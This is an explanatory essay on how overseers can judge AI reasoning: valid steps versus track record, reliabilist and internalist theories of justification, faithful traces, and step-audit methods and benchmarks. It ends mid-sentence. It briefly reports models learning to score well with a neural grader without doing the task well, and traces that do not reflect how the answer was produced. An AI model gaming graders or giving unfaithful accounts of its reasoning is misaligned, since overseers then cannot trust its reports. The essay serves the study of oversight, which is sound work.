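# Valid Reasoning or Reliable Heuristics: What Overseers Should Require of AI Systems

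## What an overseer can check

Many AI systems now give an answer together with a written account of how they reached it. An overseer is a person, team or automated system that decides whether to rely on an AI system's output, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, a team approving code, or a second AI system that screens the output of the first.

An overseer can read an AI system's account of its reasoning and accept the answer only if every step holds up, or can ignore the account and check how often the system is right. Philosophers have long faced a similar choice in debating whether a belief is justified by the reasons behind it or by the reliability of the process that produced it. Psychologists have also long argued over whether simple rules of thumb can beat careful calculation.

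### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write at length before it commits to an answer. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before or alongside its answer that reads as the steps leading to it. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that a trace is ordinary text in the same response as the answer, with special markers that let software separate the two.

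One pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains how writing out steps gets around this limit. The model records partial results and uses them when generating later tokens, and it can take more steps on harder problems. But the answer doesn't have to depend on the written steps, because the model can still answer directly from the prompt.

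Outside overseers often can't see the full trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but many Claude models return no thinking text by default.

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) contrasts two ways to score attempts. Outcome supervision rewards a model only for the final result, while process supervision rewards it for correct intermediate steps.

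*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes nearly pure outcome supervision. The model writes sixteen responses to each question. A rule scores each response by checking whether the final answer matches the known correct one and whether the reasoning and answer sit between the right tags. The content of the reasoning doesn't affect the score. Training then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

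### Valid, sound, true and reliable

Suppose a customer buys four pens at £3 each and hands over a £20 note. Asked for the change, a model writes:

> 4 × 3 = 14
>
> 20 − 14 = 8
>
> The change is £8.

Both calculations are wrong. Four threes are 12, not 14, and 20 minus 14 is 6, not 8. The first error lowers the change by £2 and the second raises it by £2, so the final answer of £8 is correct. Outcome supervision would reward this response as much as a correct calculation, while process supervision would penalise both lines.

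Truth is a property of a statement, as when "the change is £8" is true, while validity is a property of the link between statements. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as deductively valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises can be absurd. For example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, it validly follows that all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, as the pens show, so an overseer who finds a flaw in the working has not yet shown that the answer is wrong.

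A step in a trace is valid if it follows from what comes before it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, list four ways a solution can break this rule and still reach the right answer. It may supply, without saying so, a premise the question lacks, present its steps in scrambled order, omit a necessary step, or argue in a circle, asserting what it should derive. A logician could still call a solution with a missing step valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, while a teacher would take off a mark. An overseer who requires valid steps must therefore also decide how big a step may be.

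A valid step can produce a false result if it builds on an earlier mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra example. A model copies the fraction 2/5 as 3/5, makes another mistake while rearranging the equation, and gets 5x = 9x − 20. It then solves that equation correctly and reaches the wrong answer, x = 5.

A method is reliable if it gives correct answers at a high rate over a stated range of cases. How high the rate must be is a matter of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the bar for a justified belief well above one half and possibly short of certainty. For methods that work from premises, the fair measure is how often they give true conclusions when the premises are true. Deductive validity is the extreme case, which *A critical look at “critical thinking”*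 (2013), a post on the blog Error Statistics, describes as taking true premises to a true conclusion with 100% reliability.

One trace cannot show whether the pen calculation is a reliable method. If the errors were random slips, the next answer will probably be wrong. But a model that adds 2 to every product and every difference would write 5 × 3 = 17 and 20 − 17 = 5 for five pens, and £5 is again the right change. This model would always give the right change from a single purchase but always get the bill wrong. Its method therefore looks perfect or useless depending on the reference class, the set of cases over which one measures a success rate. Moving from questions about change to questions about bills is also a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and those it handles in use.

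### Forecasts and diagnoses

Most questions that people bring to an AI system, unlike sums, can't be answered by deduction alone. A doctor who sees fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray concludes that the patient has pneumonia, but a patient could have all three findings and some other disease, so the argument is not deductively valid. Adding the premise that everyone with these findings has pneumonia would make the argument valid but unsound, because that premise is false. Forecasts don't follow deductively from their evidence either, because any list of facts about the past is compatible with more than one future.

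In such cases, premises can support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) contrasts deductive entailment, which is all or nothing, with inductive support, which comes in degrees. If 62 percent of a random sample of 400 registered voters favour a candidate, that supports the conclusion that between 57 and 67 percent of all registered voters do, with a probability of at least 0.95. For a looser, everyday inference, You et al. imagine a woman called Sarah who puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset, and suggest 0.85 as a plausible probability that she is going for an evening run.

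Outside mathematics and logic, then, a valid step has to mean one that is adequately supported by what comes before it. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher quoted in Lander University's logic notes, calls such an argument inductively strong. This standard is harder for an overseer to apply, because someone must decide how much support is adequate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports that no agreed set of rules exists for good inductive inference. New evidence can also remove inductive support, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added. For example, a further scan that reveals a blood clot may undo the case for pneumonia.

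An overseer could approve every step of an argument and still have weak grounds for the conclusion, because small doubts accumulate. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

### Four questions

When people ask whether an AI system reasons well, they may be asking any of four things:

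- Is the answer right?
- Is each step valid?
- Did the trace produce the answer?
- Will the system be right next time?

An outcome audit checks a system's answers against the truth and ignores how the system reached them. Over many cases, it also gives evidence about whether the next answer will be right. A step audit checks whether each step in a trace is valid.

Whether the trace produced the answer is a separate matter, and people face it as well. *Reliabilist Epistemology* has the case of Arthur, who justifiedly believes two things from which a third follows, but who comes to believe the third by wishful thinking. He has a good argument and it is not why he holds the belief. A faithful trace is one that reflects the computation which actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) pictures this as a path: in a faithful case influence runs from the prompt through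 the trace to the answer, and in an unfaithful one it bypasses the trace. Nwadike and colleagues propose a simple test, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. (Some researchers use the word differently. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied documents, a faithful step is one that stays true to the document.)

The pen example shows that the four questions can have different answers. In every row below, the customer buys four pens with a £20 note. The table specifies how the AI reached its answer, which an overseer would normally have to find out.

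| What happened | Right answer? | Valid steps? | Trace produced the answer? | Right next time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random slips cancel: 4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 8 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| The model works correctly from an old price list and answers £8, but pens now cost £4 | No | Yes | Yes | Not until someone updates the list |
| The model writes correct working, but the £8 comes from a copy of the question in its training data | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful with new numbers |
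| A model that is right 999 times in 1,000 writes 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 9 | No | No | Yes | Almost certainly |

*From Small to Large* (2026) gives a medical example similar to the old price list. It compares two models' answers to the same exam question. Both explanations are fluent and similar in length, but they differ on one anatomical fact that determines the answer. An overseer has to know the anatomy to find the error, because checking whether each step follows from the last would not expose it.

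### Two standards and the ground between them

An overseer who applies the validity standard relies on an answer only when every step of the trace is valid and someone has checked the premises. The best reason for this standard is that a sound argument settles the case at hand without a track record. The standard therefore works for a problem unlike any the system has handled before, and for a forecast that nobody can check against the outcome for thirty years. The overseer can also use the steps to locate the error when something goes wrong.

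In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues favour supervising the process because a long-range forecast is only as good as its assumptions, evidence and reasoning. They also think feedback on results alone may produce work that looks good but is worse in ways that are hard to measure. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers favoured rewarding reasoning steps because it trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse. Nwadike and colleagues want evidence about steps because a count of right answers is little help in finding out why a system fails.

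An overseer who holds the reliability standard relies on an answer when the system has a high enough success rate on similar cases, whatever its trace looks like. People want true answers, and a success rate directly measures how often they get them, while a flawless trace can rest on a false premise or have no connection with the answer. Requiring steps also excludes methods that work without them, such as good heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information, such as sending every patient with crushing chest pain for a heart test without asking anything else. People usually contrast heuristics with formal methods, which derive answers from explicit premises or a statistical model. Examples include proofs, Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in the light of evidence) and regression.

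Reliabilist philosophers favour this standard because they hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Psychologists who defend ecological rationality favour it because they hold that a rule is rational to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where it is used. DeepSeek's researchers scored final answers by a fixed rule instead of having a second neural network grade the steps or the answers, because they had found that a model in large-scale training can learn to get high marks from such a grader without doing the task well. But their decision was about training, and a developer who trains on outcomes can still audit steps.

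Each standard depends partly on the other. Anyone who checks the steps makes mistakes at some rate, so confidence in a step audit is partly confidence in the checker. A success rate bears on the next case only if that case is similar enough to the ones already tested, and that similarity needs an argument.

Mixed standards are common, and the strictest requires both a right answer and good steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026) introduces a measure of this type, CoT-Pass@K. It should not give credit for a right answer reached through two errors that cancel out.

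Nwadike and colleagues grade the evidence in three levels. The weakest is accuracy alone, the next is accuracy with an untested trace, and the strongest is a trace whose steps have passed a check, to which they recommend adding tests of faithfulness. They score each step 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, then summarize the scores in two ways. The step validity rate averages the scores within each trace and then across traces. The verified solution rate multiplies the scores within each trace before averaging across traces, so one invalid step reduces that trace's score to 0. A ten-step trace with one invalid step scores 0.9 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so an overseer who asks for "valid reasoning" has to specify which measure they mean.

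An overseer can also choose what to audit case by case, checking outcomes when the truth will be known soon and reasoning steps when it will be known too late to help.

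## Deciding what would justify trusting an answer

An overseer who relies on an AI system's answer believes the answer is right, or close enough to act on. Process reliabilists hold that such a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Internalists hold that the believer must also be able to inspect whatever justifies it. If the reliabilists are right, an overseer could in principle be justified in accepting an answer whose derivation nobody can follow.

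### Reliable processes and inspectable reasons

The classic statement of process reliabilism comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a belief is justified depends on what causes the person to hold it.
2. The causes that people regard as good ones, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly lead to true beliefs. The causes they regard as bad ones, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often lead to error.
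3. The best explanation of this pattern is that reliability is what justifies a belief.
4. So a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, whether or not the believer can defend it.

Goldman supports the first premise with cases in which a belief is bound to be true and still seems unjustified. In one, a fraudulent logic teacher tells a man called Humperdink that any statement made up of at least forty alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink meets such a statement and believes it because of the rule. The seventh alternative happens to be "I exist", so the statement cannot be false while he believes it, but he hasn't noticed that. His belief seems unjustified because the rule is worthless and he was right only by luck.

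Reasoning needs a further condition, because good reasoning from bad premises can reach false conclusions. On Goldman's account, a conclusion is justified if sound reasoning produced it from justified beliefs, so its whole history matters. He concedes in a note that his rule would count a conclusion as justified even when small doubts have accumulated over a long series of steps. He replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such cases. An overseer who reads traces hundreds of steps long can't ignore such cases.

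The internalist argument is shorter. Laurence BonJour, whose definition Hauptli (2013) quotes in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, calls a theory internalist if it requires everything that justifies a belief to be "cognitively accessible" to the believer. From this requirement one can argue as follows:

1. A belief is justified for a person only if that person has access to everything that justifies it.
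2. A process can be reliable without the person having any access to that fact.
3. So the reliability of a process is not enough to justify a belief.

The second premise is hard to deny, so the dispute is about the first, which Goldman rejects. He thinks a belief is still justified if someone once saw compelling evidence for it but has since forgotten that evidence, even though they may be unable to defend the belief. He says the same of many beliefs held by animals and young children, who have no views about where their beliefs come from.

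### A reliable system and a user with no evidence

Internalists also have a strong case, which BonJour made famous in 1980. In *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, Rabinowitz (2006) counts it among the three most important problems for Goldman. A woman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that she or anyone else has such a power. One morning, through this power, she comes to believe that a distant friend has moved house. Most people hesitate to call her belief justified, even though the process that produced it is reliable. A clinic that installed a diagnostic system without seeing any test results would be in much the same position, even if the system were right 99 times in 100.

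Goldman had already dealt with a related case, in which Jones has genuine memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that he invented the memories. Jones still believes the memories. Goldman agrees that these beliefs are unjustified, although a reliable process caused them, so he adds a condition to his theory. A belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available, such as weighing evidence they already have, that would have led them to drop it. By this condition, an overseer who ignores credible reports of failures is not justified in relying on a system, even if the reports later turn out to be wrong.

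But Jones has evidence against his memories, while the clairvoyant has no evidence either way, so the added condition may leave her belief justified. Some philosophers accept that result. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that BonJour's case against externalism, the rival of internalism, relies on a questionable idea of what it is to believe rationally and responsibly.

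That reply is less helpful to an overseer, who is responsible for a decision and usually makes it for other people. Goldman himself distinguishes using "justified" to assess a belief someone already holds from using it to advise someone who is still deciding what to believe. An overseer is normally still deciding, and a system's reliability can't guide that decision if the overseer has no evidence of it.

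### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) offers a version of reliabilism that asks for such evidence. It was developed for computer simulations, which are a clear example of the problem. A computation is opaque to people who cannot access all the steps that would justify its result, or cannot check them all in the time they have. Someone who knows how a processor works could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". A large simulation has far too many steps for that, so if justification required checking each one, nobody would be justified in believing its results.

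Their answer comes in two stages. A researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, and needn't survey the steps. But a researcher who relies on some method of showing that the simulation is reliable must have reasons for trusting that method, a demand that ordinary reliabilists reject. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements.
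- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and one that modelled movement between whole populations.
- **Track record.** Methods that have worked tend to survive, and failures lead programmers to drop others.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic.

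Each of these methods has to be reliable too, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends. Still, their theory has a plausible implication for the clinic. The staff don't need to see how the system reached a diagnosis, but they do need reasons to think the system is reliable. Computational reliabilism is therefore a compromise with internalism, since it still requires reasons, but for trusting the system rather than for the answer itself.

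Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. A reliability indicator, in his terms, is any method, metric, practice or piece of expert knowledge that helps to make an algorithm count as reliable. He sorts indicators into three types:

- **Technical performance** covers error rates, the handling of data and faults, and tests on unfamiliar cases. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software bugs led to overdoses, failed on this count. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.
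- **Scientific practice** covers how well the people who build an algorithm have connected it with established theories, concepts and causal knowledge.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers the debates, experiments and replications through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's outputs.

Durán's main example of success is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and papers and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Its makers had built in knowledge of how drugs, genes and diseases are related. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the debate helped determine when it was safe to follow the system's suggestion.

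Durán's cautionary example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán treats this as about 95 percent accuracy, but it is actually the probability that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent. The original network had therefore found some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference may have had nothing to do with crime.

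Durán denies that anyone is justified in believing the outputs of Wu and Zhang's network, however accurate it is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang connected their two categories without using any research on crime or psychology. So the network does well on technical performance but fails on scientific practice.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. If the network were right about 95 percent of the people it was used on, an ordinary reliabilist would have to accept its outputs. But an ordinary reliabilist can reject them because the test never established that rate. About 39 percent of the photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, a far higher share than in the general public, and Durán himself doubts that the score would hold up on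 larger and more varied data. The example therefore shows that a high test score is weak evidence of reliability, but not that true reliability would be insufficient.

### Which process produced the answer?

Durán notes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success recommending cancer treatments in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement. A recommendation made in Denmark comes from both the process "Watson's recommendations" and the process "Watson's recommendations in Denmark". The two may have very different success rates, and a reliabilist has to say which rate decides whether the recommendation is justified.

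Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman acknowledged it in 1979, and Conee and Feldman (1998) developed it into a full objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief came from a visual process, from a process of identifying trees by their leaves, and from a process of identifying trees behind a solid obstruction, in this case the window. The second is very reliable and the third is generally very unreliable. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which type of process counts, their theory has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified.

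They require any solution to be principled instead of chosen case by case, to give plausible verdicts, and to remain a form of reliabilism. The last condition rules out a theory that recognises just two processes, "believing on adequate evidence" and "believing on inadequate evidence", because justification would then depend on the evidence rather than on reliability.

Reliabilists have tried several replies:

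- Goldman suggests that the relevant processes should accept any subject matter. This excludes a process such as "believing whatever the Pope asserts", but it leaves a great many others.
- Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad. A glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has.
- Ralph Baergen looks to the psychology of vision, where one theory has people classify objects roughly first and finely later. That would explain why someone looking at a distant hill has better grounds for "animal" than for "mountain goat". Conee and Feldman answer that a person trained to recognise elms, but vague about which trees are deciduous, has better grounds for the narrower belief.
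- Mark Heller argues that people use the word "reliable" without difficulty because context makes clear which process they mean.

Conee and Feldman grant that Heller is sometimes right. Suppose a man says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key, and that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means. But nobody has listed the possible processes when Smith looks at her maple, so Conee and Feldman call the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak". Jack Lyons has since proposed, in a 2019 article (abstract on PhilArchive), sorting mental processes by the algorithm they follow and its parameters.

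An overseer has an easier task than a philosopher who wants a theory of every justified belief, and can do what the car owner did. The overseer can specify the process in writing before testing it: this version of the model, with these instructions and these checks on its output, reading chest X-rays of adults at these hospitals. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues for judging the reliability of a whole workflow like this, including the steps that catch a model's errors, rather than the model alone.

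Writing the process down makes the claim of reliability definite, but it can't show that the overseer has drawn the boundary in the right place. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn that a team of a person and an AI system can do very well on average while making more errors about some groups than others. A patient from one of those groups belongs to both the overall reference class and the narrower one, and choosing between them is a separate practical problem.

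### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments that work without being able to explain why. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used that record to argue against requiring medical AI systems to be explainable. He began by contrasting medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough to justify a bridge design from theory. Doctors often lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood.

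Plausible explanations have also led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. More of them developed cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

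London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing justifies trust better than an explanation does. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would not have doctors trust a system on a good score alone, and would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it in use.

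A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the restriction matters. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But using the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. The researchers who found the problem preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London answers that the network was accurate about deaths under existing care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care.

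His critics reply that an accurate output helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly and the patient accepts it. A less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore produce better health, in which case the preference for black boxes would be the lethal prejudice. This is a good objection to comparing systems by accuracy alone, but trials that measure patients' health, as London proposes, would settle it. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, raise a problem that such trials wouldn't solve. They accept that doctors would have some obligation to follow AI systems more accurate than themselves, but argue that a doctor who can't say why a system recommends a treatment is poorly placed to help a patient weigh it against the patient's values.

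The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. A randomized trial shows that a drug causes an improvement, while a test on stored records shows only that a system's predictions match what happened. And every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, whereas a developer can change a model overnight. As Rathkopf points out, deciding whether old results still apply takes knowledge of the subject.

London's argument is about explaining how a system works or why a treatment works, so it gives an overseer no reason to reject a good argument for a particular answer. A model's written proof can be easy to check even when its internal computation is impossible to follow.

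### Finding an answer and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish between discovering a result and justifying it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but that doesn't weaken the hypothesis if experiments support it. Similarly, if someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97, it may have used a half-remembered pattern or made a thousand failed attempts first. An overseer doesn't need to know how the model found the answer, because multiplying the two numbers is enough to confirm it.

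This suggests a position between the validity standard and the reliability standard. The system can search with any heuristic, as long as the argument it finally submits is valid and has true premises. Internalists can accept this because the overseer can inspect the reasons, and reliabilists can accept it because the overseer's belief comes from her own checking, which is a reliable process. The submitted argument doesn't have to show how the system found its answer. Arthur, the wishful thinker, was not justified in his conclusion because he didn't use the good argument he had, but a friend who checked that argument could be justified in believing the same conclusion.

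Experiments can justify trusting an answer, as an argument can. Durán imagines a variant of the drug-finding system, BenevolentAI*, that has no biomedical theory built in and picks a drug from patterns in data alone. Researchers shouldn't take its suggestion at face value, but they could believe it once they had connected it with what they know about the disease and had shown in clinical trials that the drug works.

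The middle position is harder to apply when an argument is too long for a person to survey, although a computer can check some mathematical proofs step by step. Overseers can't apply it at all when nobody can write the argument. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, outputs a structure without a derivation. Scientists would lose much of the benefit of these predictions if they had to test every structure by experiment before using it, and nobody can test a storm forecast before the day it covers. This weakens an objection Rathkopf considers, that the missing derivation doesn't matter because the system only has to make discoveries, which scientists can then test.

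In such cases people need grounds for relying on an answer that they have neither derived nor tested, and Rathkopf finds those grounds in the workflow. AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents a neat, compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced these errors in training but couldn't eliminate them, so they added ways to catch them:

1. The system generates many candidate structures for each molecule.
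2. A ranking step marks down candidates in which too many atoms overlap. It favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, as stretches without a stable shape usually are.
3. A part of the network trained to predict errors estimates how accurate the chosen structure is around each atom.

The developers checked that low scores identify the unstable stretches in proteins that the structure-generating part was not trained on. A biologist can then rely on one region of a predicted structure and treat another with caution.

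SEEDS, an AI system for weather forecasting, needs a different safeguard. It uses a few conventional forecasts to generate many more, typically 512. Any of these might combine temperatures and pressures that could never occur together, and there are too many possible inconsistencies to test for them all. Bad forecasts do little harm to the whole set if they are rare and don't all err in the same direction. Even so, if 30 out of 100 forecasts show rain, the chance of rain isn't necessarily 30 percent. The developers first had to correct for bias and compare the resulting probabilities with weather records they had kept out of training.

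Rathkopf argues that people can build workflows like these only for subjects they already understand well. Before they had AI systems to correct, chemists knew that atoms can't overlap, and meteorologists knew how air pressure varies with temperature and height. People have no comparable knowledge connecting faces with crime, so they can't build a filter for Wu and Zhang's network.

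## Checking a reasoning trace step by step

When a system does supply an argument, an overseer can check the argument itself. Suppose a passenger's train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, and she then has a 20-minute walk to a meeting that starts at 16:00. Asked whether she will be on time, a model writes:

> 1. The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes.
> 2. 95 minutes is 1 hour 45 minutes, so she arrives at 15:55.
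> 3. With the walk, she reaches the meeting at 16:15.
> 4. A taxi might be quicker, but the question gives no taxi time.
> 5. Correction: 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so she arrives at 15:45.
> 6. With the walk, she reaches the meeting at 16:05, five minutes late.

A step audit of this trace has four stages:

1. Split the trace into separate claims. Line 2 contains a false conversion and a correct addition, since 1 hour 45 minutes after 14:10 is indeed 15:55. An auditor who treated the line as one claim would know only that something in it is wrong.
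2. Separate the premises from the claims the model derived. The times come from the question, so the auditor compares them with the question. The model also assumes, without saying so, that the train will run on time, and the auditor adds that to the list of premises.
3. Check the derived claims in order, using only the premises and the derived claims accepted so far. The conversion in line 2 fails. The arrival at 15:55 then fails because it needs the conversion, and so does 16:15.
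4. Settle the corrections and dead ends. Line 5 replaces the conversion, so the auditor discards the old one with everything that rests on it and checks the new one afresh. Nothing rests on the remark about taxis, so it doesn't count against the conclusion.

What remains is a valid argument that she will be five minutes late.

The overseer should decide before the audit whether errors that the model later withdrew count against it. Those errors don't matter if the overseer only wants to know whether the final argument is good. In *LogiNumSynth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ask each model to summarize its reasoning at the end, use a second model to extract the steps, and compare them with a solution that a program worked out. On the easiest problems, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave the right answer 33 percent of the time but scored only 4 percent on its steps. Summaries make auditing easier,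 but they can omit the step on which the answer depended.

### How an early error spreads

Automated audits often go wrong at the third stage. In an example from You et al., a model must apply rules that link meaningless symbols. The model correctly reaches AZ. It then uses a rule that isn't in the puzzle to get from AZ to SG, and a real rule to get from SG to C6. A language model that judged the whole chain at once rejected the step to SG but accepted the step to C6, although the chain hadn't established SG.

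Their method, ARES, avoids this by keeping doubtful claims out of the premises some or all of the time. It relies on an entailment model, which is a language model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly a set of premises supports a claim. ARES works as follows:

1. Start with the premises, each of which has a stated probability of being true (usually 1).
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the current set supports the next claim.
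3. Add the claim to the set with that probability, so that a claim with support of 0.9 goes in nine times out of ten.
4. Continue to the end of the trace, then repeat the whole run many times. Each claim's score is its average support over all the runs.

In symbols, the score of claim k is

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(α, claim k)

where α is one possible selection of the earlier claims, Pr(α) is the probability of that selection, and E is the support it gives to claim k. Twenty earlier claims allow more than a million selections, which is why ARES samples them instead of adding them all up.

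Suppose the premises support claim A at 0.9, while claim B has support of 0.95 when A is in the set and 0.1 when it isn't. B's score is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. If A were a mistake with support of only 0.05, B's score would fall to 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.14, even though the step from A to B is as good as before. In the symbol puzzle, ARES gave 0.79 and 0.82 to the last two correct steps and 0 to the two steps after them. Since correct steps can score well below 1, an overseer needs a threshold for rejecting a step, and You and colleagues set theirs using traces whose errors they already knew.

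ARES has a statistical guarantee that covers only sampling error. For a trace with ten derived claims, 265 runs give 90 percent confidence that every score is within 0.1 of its exact value, which is the score the same entailment model would give if ARES averaged over every possible selection. If the entailment model misjudges a step, more runs won't correct the mistake. ARES also takes the split into claims as given, so it can't find an error inside a claim.

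The researchers tested ARES on artificial puzzles from which they had removed a rule that the trace needed. Their measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. ARES scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, where the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. The advantage almost vanished on two existing collections of solutions. ARES tied at 0.64 with a judge that read the whole trace on one, and scored 0.71 on the other, against 0.70 for a method that trusted every earlier claim. You et al. explain that errors spread less in those collections and that the labels don't always record the spread. ARES is therefore most useful for long traces in which later steps depend heavily on earlier ones.

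### Experts, language model judges and step scorers

A model can reach a right answer through many bad steps. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems. A much easier problem of the same kind is to find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model might try a = b = 1, which limits C to 2, then a = 1 and b = 4, which limits it to 2.5, and answer 2. The answer is correct, but two cases can't prove a claim about all positive numbers. A proof could use the fact that (√a − √b)² is never negative.

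One language model judge compared the final answers. Four others checked the steps for conclusions drawn from special cases, gaps in the logic, unjustified rounding, and arithmetic errors. A solution had to pass all five judges. xAI's Grok 3 mini scored 71.5 percent on final answers alone, but 6.0 percent when the steps were judged too. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 percent on the stricter measure, and letting it write eight times as much did not change its score.

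Some of the drop may come from mistakes by the judges. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on a separate set of solutions. The arithmetic judge matched those labels 71 percent of the time, and the other three step judges matched them 91, 96 and 96 percent of the time. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on Grok 3 mini's solutions, and every mistake was a wrongful rejection, mistakes could explain at most 29 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 46 points of the 65.5-point drop. At least 19 points would still come from flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

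Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested the checkers. They collected 200 solutions by three leading models of the time to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad problems. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. That is too slow for routine use. The graders failed any step that contained a mistake, lacked enough support or rested on an earlier mistake, and passed 58 percent. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps passed, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

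The researchers then had 29 automated checkers grade the same steps. The table gives some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of good items a checker passes and the percentage of bad items it catches. Random guessing scores 50.

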